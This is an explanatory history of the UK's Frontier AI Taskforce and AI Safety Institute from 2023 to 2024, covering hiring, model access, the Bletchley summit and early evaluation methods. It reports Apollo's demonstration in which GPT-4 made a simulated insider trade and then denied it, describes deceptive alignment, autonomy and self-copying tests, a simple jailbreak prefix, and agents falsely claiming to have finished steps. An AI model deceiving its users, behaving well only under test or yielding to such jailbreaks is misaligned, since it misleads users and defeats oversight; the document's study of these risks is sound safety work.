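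Chowdhury's position is less clear. In the October report, Hogarth wrote that she would be "working with the Taskforce" and did not call her a Research Director, but by February 2024 he was saying that he had announced her as one. By then the two sides had agreed to look for other ways of collaborating, partly so she could continue her other projects. She had earlier led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, and in 2023 she led the organisation of a very large public event at the DEF CON hacking conference, where visitors tried to make chatbots misbehave.

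### How many came from the labs

Leung is the only person in the table who left a frontier lab. At OpenAI, she had led work on how companies and governments should handle artificial general intelligence, including regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for the company's upcoming models. She therefore knew how a lab makes decisions about a new model, which few officials did, but she came from governance work, not from a team that trains models.

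Some less prominent recruits may also have come from the labs. In the Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth named five places where some of his researchers had gained experience. Two were companies, DeepMind (a frontier lab) and Microsoft (OpenAI's largest backer). The others were Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which are non-profits that work on AI risk, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Hogarth did not name the researchers or say whether they had come directly from these places, so "experience from DeepMind" could describe a senior scientist who resigned to join the government or a student who had spent a summer there.

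The Taskforce mostly hired people who studied frontier AI at universities and non-profits. TIME wrote in January 2025 that the institute had "poached big-name researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind". That was fair by then, because Irving had joined, but in October 2023 only Leung fitted the description.

Eric Schmidt was probably too pessimistic when he claimed that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. If he was right, the Taskforce had hired largely from the wrong places. But people at universities and non-profits had spent years finding faults in language models they had not built, and an evaluator needs that skill more than the ability to train a model. They were less likely to know how the next generation of models would differ from the current one, so the Taskforce still had to ask the companies about that.

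### The experience count

In September 2023 Hogarth introduced the total years of frontier AI research experience in his team as a metric. He was tentative at first, writing "If this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI". In October he wrote that he had already promised to hold the Taskforce accountable by it, which slightly overstated what he had written in September. By February 2024 it was "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

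| Date | Years of experience | Average rise per week since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | |
| 7 September 2023 | over 50 | about 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | about 13 |
| January 2024 | 168 | between 1 and 2 |

Hogarth's measure of experience made some sense because it rose only when he hired people who knew about AI. The Taskforce could have doubled its headcount by transferring officials from elsewhere in DSIT, but that would not have shown whether it could test a model. The measure also gave outsiders a figure to follow, which few new government units offer. Even if the October figure was three times too high, the Taskforce had nearly seventeen times as much experience as in June.

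In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the institute had "onboarded 23 technical researchers". He did not say whether these were the same people who had 168 years of experience between them. If they were, they averaged about 7.3 years each, which is plausible for a team of professors, engineers and recent PhDs.

AISI's *Third progress report*, a short notice on the institute's website, makes the sum more doubtful because it describes the 23 as new researchers since October. The research engineer advert asked for at least four years' experience. If all 23 had met that standard, they would have added at least 92 years, but total experience rose by only 18. People with more than 70 years of experience between them would have had to leave in about three months, and the known departures of Krueger and Chowdhury cannot plausibly account for that. More likely, the 23 included people who had joined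 before November, and the report used "new" loosely.

The October figures are similarly puzzling. A minister told Parliament in a written answer that DSIT had 14 researchers in the Taskforce. The copy on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, has no date, but the minister used the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which was used only from 7 September to early November. Those 14 people would have averaged between three and four years of experience each based on the September total, but almost eleven based on the October total.

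With eleven years' experience, the average researcher would have started at the beginning of 2013, nearly three years before OpenAI was founded and almost ten before ChatGPT was released. If the October answer and the October count describe the same group, Hogarth must have counted a good deal of earlier machine learning research as frontier AI. He may also have included people whom the minister left out, such as secondees or part-time advisers. He did not publish a definition, so nobody else can repeat the calculation.

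The total also isn't weighted by hours worked. A professor with twelve years of experience who worked for the Taskforce one day a week would add six times as much to it as a full-time engineer with two years, despite working a fifth as many days. This matters because some of the most experienced early recruits had other jobs.

The count of years of experience also doesn't measure turnover. If a team loses a researcher with eight years of experience and hires another with eight, the count stays the same, though the newcomer may need months to learn how the tests work. The count rises even without hiring, because everyone who stays gains a year every year. A team of 23 would add almost six years in three months this way, about a third of the rise between November and January.

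Hogarth's total also doesn't show how relevant the researchers' experience was to the Taskforce's work. The Taskforce needed people who could tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and people who knew how hostile states attack computer networks, but a biologist or intelligence officer with that knowledge might add nothing to the total. Six years of research on an older type of AI could count for more than two years spent testing the latest language models. A better record would have given the number of full-time staff, how long they stayed and which tests they could run without outside help. The total is good evidence that DSIT had moved quickly to hire AI researchers, but weak evidence of how much testing they could do.

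### Criticism of the recruits' outlook

On 30 October 2023, the day Hogarth announced the figure of 150 years, The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, attacked the people behind the Taskforce in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). It argued that private interests could unduly influence them and that some of them were followers of effective altruism. It also objected to the focus on frontier AI, which it thought drew attention away from harms that existing systems were already causing and suited large technology companies very well.

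Krueger was the main example among the researchers. The Citizens reported that he had helped obtain a $2.4 million grant for Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism. He had also worked as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, and had received about $2.3 million from its funders. The Citizens did not say what the $2.3 million was for. Academics usually spend grants of that size on students, staff and computing, so it would be a mistake to assume it was personal income.

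The Citizens made similar points about Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, which then employed him. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center by 2023. People in this field knew and funded one another, but The Citizens did not identify any Taskforce decision that these connections had distorted.

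The complaint about a shared outlook has more evidence behind it and does not depend on anyone's funding. Three of the five organisations where Hogarth said in September that his recruits had gained experience worked mainly on making AI safe or keeping it under human control. Bengio, Krueger and Rajkumar had all worked at Mila. Hogarth himself had warned in a national newspaper that AI might destroy humanity. A group like this could easily agree that catastrophic risks deserved most of its attention without hearing the opposite case from a colleague. None of the Taskforce's named researchers came from Timnit Gebru's institute, which was making that opposite case publicly in 2023.

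Researchers' shared beliefs probably affect which tests they choose more than the results. If a model gives a working recipe for a nerve agent, an optimist and a pessimist will both see it in the transcript, but they may disagree about whether to spend the next month on nerve agents or on unfair decisions about welfare benefits. The researchers were not entirely free to choose, since ministers had asked the Taskforce to concentrate on frontier AI safety, and a more varied team would have had the same brief.

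The Taskforce had already begun to address social harms when the article appeared. Siddarth and Huang's secondment, announced in September, was specifically to work on tests of AI's social effects, but The Citizens did not mention it. Chowdhury's appointment became public on the same day as the article, so the article could not have covered it. She had spent much of her career on the present harms that critics accused the Taskforce of neglecting. In its advert for research engineers, the Taskforce also listed "current and future societal harms" alongside misuse and loss of control, and welcomed applicants "from all walks of life".

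Ministers also planned to widen the range of advice to DSIT as a whole. The members of the AI Council, an older panel of outside experts, had finished their terms, and an MP or peer asked why DSIT had disbanded it and whether any members had joined the Taskforce. Scully (2023), in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, replied for the government on 26 October that DSIT would set up a wider group of advisers "to expand the diversity of input on policy issues". More varied advice might have helped ministers question the Taskforce's priorities, but it would not have changed who was designing the tests.

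Yann LeCun, who scorned "doomers", welcomed the institute that succeeded the Taskforce, in a comment Hogarth reprinted. He thought AI safety was full of "wild speculations" and badly designed studies, and needed reliable data. On that view, the testers' expectations matter less, provided they publish enough for sceptics to check their work.

The social-harm appointments only partly answered the critics. Siddarth, Huang and Chowdhury all had their own organisations to return to, and Chowdhury's formal role ended within about three months. The institute did not announce a lasting research director for societal impacts until February 2024, when Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took the role. For most of its existence, the Taskforce had fewer people to argue for research on social harms than for work on catastrophic risk.

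The Taskforce would have struggled to hire a team that nobody could object to. Researchers from the labs had recent knowledge of the models, but they also had friends at the companies and sometimes owned shares in them. People from the safety non-profits usually had fewer ties to industry but were more likely to share beliefs and funders. Specialists in present-day harms might have provided a useful balance, though fewer of them had tested models for biological or cyber risks. The Taskforce took some people from each group and drew most of its named organisations from the safety world, which was quick and gave it relevant skills.

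DSIT did not respond when The Citizens asked what its normal policy on conflicts of interest meant in practice for the people it had named.

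## Building testing capacity before the Bletchley summit

To test a frontier model, the researchers Hogarth had hired by October 2023 needed a company's permission to use it, computers for the heavier experiments, and tasks and scoring rules that would show whether the model was dangerous. Their deadline was the global AI safety summit Sunak had promised, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November.

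A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare it as one of Sunak's two representatives, told MPs that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, largely with its own staff (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He thought this was responsible but doubted that it would happen again. OpenAI had no significant rival in chatbots at the time, whereas by late 2023 every month of testing would delay a product while competitors sold theirs.

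### Access to the models

On 12 June 2023, six days before ministers named Hogarth as chair, Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Early access suggests seeing a model before its release, but priority access could mean little more than being first in line for a model other customers would also get. Because of the "or", a company could arguably keep the promise without ever showing the government an unreleased model. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

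There are several levels of access, and each allows tests that the previous one does not:

- With a chat window, a tester can type questions as a customer would.
- With a programming connection, the tester can send thousands of automated prompts.
- With fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen data, the tester can add specialist knowledge or try to remove a model's habit of refusing.
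- With the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, the tester can run the model on a separate machine and study its internal workings.

Hogarth's account of the promise became more cautious during the autumn. In September he wrote in the Taskforce's first progress report that the three companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". In the second, on 30 October, twenty weeks after Sunak's speech, the Taskforce was still working with the companies "to secure this world first model access". The Financial Times reported that officials were also negotiating over how far they could examine the models' inner workings, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*.

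On 8 November, after the summit, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the access agreements with the three labs were still "being negotiated". He said they were very complex because they had to protect commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The two sides may already have settled some terms, since earlier in the hearing he had mentioned "the agreements that we have", under which the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future model. This restriction was important to the government because testers' questions about nerve agents, for example, would reveal what officials know and what worries them.

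Clifford also said the government was not asking for the weights "at this stage". He wanted testers to have, at minimum, each model in the form the public would get. They would test a chatbot through its chat window, and would also test fine-tuning if customers could fine-tune the model. If a company planned to publish a model in full, testers would need the full model.

This was a reasonable way to test what an ordinary customer could do with a model, but it was less useful for testing what information the model contained. A chatbot may contain information about a virus that it refuses to discuss, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusal away. Hogarth had complained in his April essay that only the companies could use models in their original state. Seven months later, the government he worked for was not yet asking for the access that would have fully solved that problem.

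On the first day of the summit, the Taskforce could use released models much as any customer could, and three companies had promised it access to unreleased ones. Hogarth first reported tests on unreleased models in February 2024.

### Computing power

Testers need little computing power of their own to question a company's model, because it runs on the company's machines. They need much more to fine-tune a model themselves or to do interpretability research, which examines a model's internal calculations to work out how it reaches an answer. Both require graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips developers use to train AI.

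The companies were far ahead of the Taskforce in computing. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September that the amount of computing used for a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. Clifford repeated a rumour that GPT-4 had cost about $60 million to train, and expected the next models to cost 10 to 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion. The Taskforce could not have built such a model with £100 million, but it only had to test models, which costs much less than training them.

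In September, the Taskforce was working with the Downing Street data science team (10DS) to give its researchers computing power for fine-tuning and interpretability. Hogarth did not report how many chips they could use. For larger experiments, he was relying on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs planned for the University of Bristol, which the Taskforce had helped DSIT and the university to launch. In October he wrote that these "great strides fundamentally change" the projects his researchers could take on. This was premature because, as he indicated in the same passage, the machine had not yet been built.

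On 1 November ministers announced more money for Isambard-AI and a second machine, Dawn, in Cambridge. Both would be part of the AI Research Resource, a £300 million national network for researchers, which ministers expected to increase Britain's AI supercomputing capacity thirtyfold. The next day, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, they promised the new institute priority access to the machines, which it would share with many other researchers. At the time of the summit, though, the Taskforce's team mainly had whatever computing 10DS could provide.

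### The eleven partner organisations

A good test needs a task, the tools the model may use, a way to score the result and usually something to compare it with, such as how well a person does with a search engine. Designing a test for bioweapons takes different expertise from designing one for computer attacks. The Taskforce relied on partners to cover some subjects, and by 30 October it had eleven.

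| Partner | Work the Taskforce described |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assessing catastrophic risks just beyond the abilities of current models |
| Redwood Research and RAND | Helping with the same agenda |
| Trail of Bits | Risks where frontier AI and cybersecurity meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Tests of social effects, through two secondees |
| Center for AI Safety | Links with the wider scientific community |
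| Apollo Research | Risks from losing human control of AI |
| OpenMined | Technical infrastructure for safety research across governments and research organisations |
| Gryphon Scientific, Advai and Faculty | Named in the October report without a description |

ARC Evals brought its experience of testing models for autonomy. A model that could obtain computing power, copy itself onto another machine and adapt when something went wrong might keep running after its operators tried to stop it. Testers can set the component tasks separately, so the tests are useful even before a model can do all of them. The number of tasks a current model completes gives some warning of what its successor might do.

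Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, worked on cyber risks. Heidy Khlaaf, who led its side of the collaboration, had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code, while working at OpenAI. A model that writes software well can also help someone write malware, so testers need to judge both whether its code works and whether it gives an attacker anything new.

Gryphon Scientific was an American consultancy that specialised in biological risks. Neither of the Taskforce's two 2023 progress reports explains what the firm contributed. Biology is especially hard to test because a tester cannot safely follow a model's recipe for a dangerous virus to see whether it works. Specialists have to read the answer and judge which steps are right, which are missing and whether a beginner could fill the gaps.

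Apollo Research studied deception and was particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. If a model could recognise a test and behave well during it, the results on biology and cyber risks would also be unreliable.

The Taskforce's partnerships ranged from close to loose. It was starting a "deep collaboration" with Trail of Bits but only "engaging with" Redwood Research and RAND, and it did not list the tests each partner had delivered. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, told MPs that few outside organisations had the necessary expertise and that some were very small. The Taskforce therefore depended on a small group of specialists as well as on the labs. Hogarth had held a stake in one of the partners, Faculty. The network grew quickly after the summit, and the AI Safety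 Institute later counted 22 partners.

### The demonstrations on 1 November

Hogarth's team and its partners prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress for the first day of the summit. Misuse meant using a model to carry out attacks, such as a large cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. Unpredictable progress meant that new models could have abilities their developers had not foreseen. Clifford said a presentation opened each roundtable. The first roundtable dealt with risks to global safety from misuse, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

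Clifford told MPs about the demonstration on societal harm. The team changed the cues a model received about a user's social class and compared its advice. The model gave less ambitious advice when the cues suggested that the user was working class. This is a sound design, because if two requests differ only in the cue, the cue is probably the reason for the different answers. However, Clifford did not say how many requests the team tried or how large the difference was, and one would need both figures to judge how serious the problem was.

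The best-documented demonstration, on loss of control, came from Apollo. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 played Alpha, an investment manager for a fictional company called WhiteStone Inc. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, the experiment went as follows:

1. Simulated employees told the model that the company was struggling and needed good results.
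2. They gave it inside information about a coming merger that would raise another company's share price, and told it that trading on such information was illegal. The model acknowledged that it should not use the tip.
3. Another message suggested that the company was in financial trouble. The model concluded that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk" and bought the shares.
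4. When asked whether it had used inside information, it denied it.

The trade involved no real money. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that the behaviour occurred consistently under different degrees of pressure, and that the model "doubles down" when someone asks explicitly about the trade.

This example proved that GPT-4 could hide an illegal act from its user without being told to, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Apollo had searched for a situation that would produce the behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that such situations were "hard-ish to find" and that he found this "a little bit soothing". He also said the model was not plotting and called its behaviour "more of an accident". That was much milder than Apollo's video, which presented a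 real model deceiving its users "on its own, without being instructed to do so". Both descriptions can be true, since nobody told the model to lie, but a minister who saw only the video could easily have been more alarmed than Hobbhahn was.

Nearly three years later, Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, questioned whether the experiment showed an intention to deceive. He imagined a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and hide the fact, with no intention connecting the two. Language models also choose words partly at random, so one false answer may not reflect what a model was most likely to say. He proposed checking whether a model denies trades it has made more often than it admits to trades it has not made. Random errors would produce both kinds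 of false answer, while a model that lied for advantage would mostly make false denials.

This objection is weaker against a result that Apollo obtained repeatedly, since chance is unlikely to explain repeated denials. Shkolnikov had another argument that is harder to dismiss. Apollo had supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, and changing the instructions substantially changed how often the model made the illegal trade, so GPT-4 may have been continuing a familiar story about a desperate trader. That would hardly matter to a bank that let such a model control its trades, because its managers would be misled either way. It matters much more to a government trying to predict whether later models will deceive people in unscripted situations.

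The demonstration was also limited evidence of the government's own ability to test AI. Members of the Taskforce presented it, but Apollo had run the experiment. The model was already public, so the work did not depend on the early access the labs had promised. Mian acknowledged that much of the work shown at the summit had not been peer reviewed. When asked whether the committee could see the presentations, he said he would come back with an answer.

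### The Bletchley agreement on testing

On 2 November, Sunak chaired a session on testing with the heads of the companies and a smaller group of governments. The UK government published the resulting statement as *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, together with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Officials counted Google and Google DeepMind as one company, for a total of nine.

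These participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models against critical national security, safety and societal risks. They agreed that new models needed rigorous assessment before and after release, and that developers had a responsibility to test their own. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed in their countries. They also planned to invest in public testing, share results where they could do so safely, and eventually develop common standards.

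The companies did not agree to hand over any particular model, to allow a minimum time for testing or to delay a release if testers found something dangerous. The statement assigned each government the testing of models developed in its own country, and most of the labs were American, so Britain did not get the lead in testing their models. A proviso preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens from models used in their countries, but it did not mention access before release.

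British officials described the agreement more strongly. Clifford told MPs that the companies would work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. In February 2024, Hogarth wrote that the companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". Clifford may have been reporting what people said at the meeting, and the companies may have meant to do as he described. But when discussing the agreement's legal force, he told MPs that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

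The statement still had some value. The June promise had covered three companies, and six more had now publicly accepted a role for governments in testing. A company that later refused testing would have to explain itself to several governments, including its own. This pressure works best on a company that cares about its reputation with those governments, and less well when a rival is about to release a better product.

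China did not take part in the testing session. It had joined 27 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on the risks of frontier AI, and its minister attended a parallel meeting on the second day. Clifford denied that there had been a disagreement. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and that the governments lacked the security ties that such intrusive testing required. His reasoning was less convincing for open models, which people in other countries can download once they are published.

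### How the Taskforce became AISI

Sunak announced on 26 October that he would create an AI Safety Institute. On 2 November ministers launched it by converting the Taskforce, and published its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The Taskforce's researchers formed the institute's initial core, Hogarth stayed as chair, the advisory board continued, and the department prepared to look for a chief executive.

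Only part of the original Taskforce became the institute. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities went to policy teams in DSIT. These had been the main aims of the £100 million announcement in April. Within seven months, safety testing had gone from one of several aims to the organisation's whole purpose.

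The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and share information with governments, companies and the public. Ministers were explicit that it was not a regulator. It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions about release. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told the chair of the Lords committee that one reason for governments to run national security tests themselves was that such work "could have legal ramifications for private actors".

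Ministers called the institute permanent and promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024-25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute showed it still needed that much public money. They did not establish it in law, so a later government could close or reshape it without asking Parliament to repeal an Act.

Ministers also had to ask the companies again for access to their models, because the June promise had been to the Taskforce. In the founding paper, ministers wrote that they "will seek" the same access for AISI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all welcomed the institute on its first day, and Hogarth called the support of governments and companies "an important validation". The companies' approval was useful to him because he needed their models, but they had little reason to object to a tester that could not stop a release.

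### Who shaped the summit

In his February 2024 report, Hogarth credited his team's demonstrations and a government paper on AI risks that drew on previously classified information with "2 important outcomes": the companies' agreement on testing and the decision to create AISI.

Sunak announced the institute six days before the demonstrations to delegates at Bletchley, so they cannot have caused his decision. He may have seen the Taskforce's work earlier, and its success in hiring probably made a permanent body look feasible.

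Others also did much of the groundwork for the testing agreement. Sunak had announced both the summit and the first three access promises before Hogarth took office, and seven of the nine companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. According to Clifford, British officials decided early on to hold a separate session for like-minded countries. Clifford led the preparations with his fellow representative, Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford. Clifford praised DSIT's AI policy staff for ten weeks of work with other governments. Between them, the Taskforce and the summit teams held senior meetings with more than 30 countries. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* credited the British government with choosing a precise scope, the safety of foundation models at the research frontier.

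The Taskforce influenced the summit's discussions, and Mian said its early findings "animated" the roundtables. It also gave Sunak a team that could plausibly do the testing he was asking companies to accept. That request would have been strange coming from a department with one frontier researcher. Officials came to know Yoshua Bengio through the Taskforce's advisory board, and Britain persuaded him to chair an international report on the science of AI safety. Clifford was both the board's vice-chair and Sunak's representative, so the Taskforce and the summit were never wholly separate efforts.

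Hogarth, Clifford and Mian were all describing their own work, and none of them could say what the companies would have signed without the demonstrations. Downing Street and the diplomats probably had more say over who came and what they signed. The Taskforce's researchers had a stronger influence on the discussion of risks. They now had to build the tests, with the next generation of models due within months.

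## The institute's first staff changes and model tests, November 2023 to December 2024

On 5 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield were joining AISI as research directors and that David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury were leaving. The Politico newsletter *Rishi bides his time on AI* (Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke, 2024) counted Krueger and Chowdhury among the institute's most high-profile hires and said they had stayed less than six months.

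Krueger's job had always been limited. Chowdhury was probably the bigger loss, because she was AISI's best-known specialist in the harms AI was already causing. Summerfield, who took charge of research on social effects, had started working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up.

### Why Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind

Irving had led a safety team at OpenAI before he moved to Google DeepMind. He was best known for "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than people. In a debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024, two months after Hogarth announced his appointment.

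Irving explained the move that October in *Why I joined AISI*. He wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought that most people at the labs meant well, but that market forces kept pushing them to put speed before caution, and that governments could help them coordinate on something safer. He also expected to make more difference at AISI than in a lab's safety team, because very few senior researchers did technical work for policymakers. All but one of the many people he asked for advice favoured AISI.

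A more personal reason was that safety work inside a lab can also speed up AI development. Irving believed the benefits outweighed this risk in many cases, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

His account was partly a recruitment notice, since he published it on AISI's website and ended by inviting readers to apply. In 2023 he had assumed that he was giving up most technical safety research to advise policymakers, because he thought such research belonged in the labs, which had scale and access to the models. In *Reflections on AISI*, in 2026, he called this "a bad take". He had found far more for independent researchers to do than he expected, though he still thought some work was easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need full access to the inner workings of the newest models.

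While deciding whether to join AISI, Irving asked what he would do there if others were already covering evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He spent most of his first months on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He worked on cases for loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human direction.

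Officials also used him as an adviser. Within days of his arrival, they asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments that 16 AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models.

### Team size and the San Francisco office

In February 2024, when AISI had 23 technical researchers, Hogarth set a public target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published on 20 May, he put the number at over 30 and announced that Jade Leung was now chief technology officer.

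At that rate of about two recruits a month, AISI would have ended the year with roughly 45 researchers, so it needed to hire somewhat faster to reach even the bottom of its range. It is not clear whether it did. *Our First Year*, a review that November by Leung and the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, gave no figure for staff. They might have been expected to mention a team of 50 if they had one, but the omission is weak evidence either way.

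On 20 May AISI announced plans for an office in San Francisco to recruit staff, work closely with the new American AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and get to know more of the research community. The location made sense because UK AISI's main competitors for staff were in the Bay Area. Hogarth promised that job adverts would follow soon. UK AISI's list of its main announcements from 2023 to early 2026 includes the plan but no opening.

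### How AISI tests a model

In February 2024 Hogarth listed four areas for testing: misuse (limited to chemical and biological dangers and cyberattacks), effects on society, systems that act with some independence, and the strength of safeguards. AISI's testers used several methods across these areas because each method can catch some of what the others miss.

Automated question sets are the quickest tests to run. Software sends a model hundreds of questions on a subject such as virology, and a second AI model usually marks the answers. Human experts also mark a sample to check the automated marking. Question sets are easy to repeat on every new model, but a model that gives the textbook answer may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory.

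Red-teaming is slower and relies on people. A specialist in, say, biological weapons questions the model about a scenario and follows up on promising answers. Machine learning experts also try to get past its safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

Agent tasks measure what a model can do when it is able to act. Testers connect the model to tools and put it in a sealed virtual computer, where it can do no damage outside. The British and American institutes built their agents around a simple loop:

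1. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of its tools and a record of what it has done so far.
2. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file.
3. The software carries out the action inside the virtual computer and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit.

The software around the model, known as a scaffold, can change the result considerably. With a poor scaffold, a capable model may fail because it cannot recover from a badly formatted command. AISI therefore tested its own scaffold on GAIA, a public set of tasks for AI assistants, and scored 25 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the best scaffold on the public ranking.

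Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. The institutes often reported "Pass@N", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. This is a fair measure for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't, but it would overstate the reliability of a model giving medical advice.

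Human uplift studies come closest to measuring the danger itself. Testers recruit people who resemble possible users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and compare how well they do on a potentially harmful task with and without a model's help. AISI ran these studies as randomised controlled trials, the design used to test drugs. A trial can show that a model that scores well on a question set gives people no practical advantage, but it needs many participants and takes much longer. AISI was running such trials by May 2024, although the results it published that year from its main testing exercises came from the quicker methods.

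### Inspect

AISI's engineers wrote a software library called Inspect to run these tests. It handles the parts common to most evaluations, including writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding a conversation over several turns and having another model mark the answers. This lets a biologist designing a test concentrate on the questions.

In the spring of 2024, AISI made Inspect free for anyone to use and adapt. Hogarth wrote that he was not sure how common it was for governments to release open-source software, and asked readers to try Inspect and send feedback. On 13 November AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. By then, according to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using Inspect.

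The release of Inspect let other people run some of the tests that AISI could not do itself, in a form that AISI could read and repeat. Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, which had contracts with AISI, had told the Guardian in February 2024 that the institute might end up "red teaming everything" and fall behind as new models came out. He preferred that it set standards for other governments and companies to test against. According to the article, which Faculty reposted on its website, AISI had acknowledged that it could not test every released model and would concentrate on the most advanced.

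The American institute is the clearest example. When its staff tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, they rebuilt a public set of hacking challenges from Stanford to run on agents made with Inspect. Using the same software let the two governments compare methods in some detail, which is difficult when each has written its own.

This kind of influence is limited, because a company that uses Inspect still chooses which tests to run and whether to publish the results. It may also have picked the library simply because it was free and well made. Even so, a team of about 30 people had built a tool that the labs found useful, without needing any access from them.

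### Tests of five public models, April 2024

AISI published its first detailed results on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. Its staff had tested five publicly available language models in April. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* calls them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them. Later models have far surpassed these results, which now mainly show what a government could measure six months after Bletchley.

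For chemistry and biology, the testers wrote more than 600 private questions. Some covered textbook biology, while others required knowledge from particular papers, laboratory experience or an understanding of laboratory robots. The testers compared the models with people who had doctorates or relevant work experience. These experts could search the web and take up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often, and Green was slightly weaker.

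The phrase "expert-level knowledge" in AISI's summary of these results needs some care because the human comparison groups were so small. Only two experts answered the basic biology questions, and three answered each of the advanced chemistry and laboratory automation sets, so different experts could easily have produced a different average. In a check, the automated marker passed fewer than 1 per cent of the answers that human markers had failed, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, its agreement with the human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the human markers themselves. AISI also acknowledged that the questions mostly tested whether a model could retrieve knowledge, and said it was developing tests of longer scientific work.

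The cyber tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player must break into a file or server to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's testers gave the models 83 public challenges written for secondary school students, 12 for university students and 10 that they had commissioned privately, with three attempts at each. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges. At university level they sometimes worked out how a program functioned but made no progress on the other types of problem. AISI included the private challenges because a model may have seen published solutions to the public ones during training. The models did about as well on the private challenges, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the results.

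AISI tried three of the models as agents on software tasks. Purple and Blue completed between 20 and 40 per cent of tasks that would take a human engineer less than an hour, and Green completed under 10 per cent. Purple and Blue also attempted tasks that would take a person more than four hours, and up to 20, but finished none. They often began with a sensible plan, then failed to test their work or correct an early mistake. Sometimes a model reported that it had completed a step when it had not.

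The models did worst in the tests of their safeguards. Most usually refused when testers asked harmful questions directly, though Green complied with up to 28 per cent of the questions in AISI's private set. The testers then used simple attacks, roughly like telling a model to begin its reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help". When testers tried each question five times, the models complied at least once with almost every question. AISI published these results for four of the five models.

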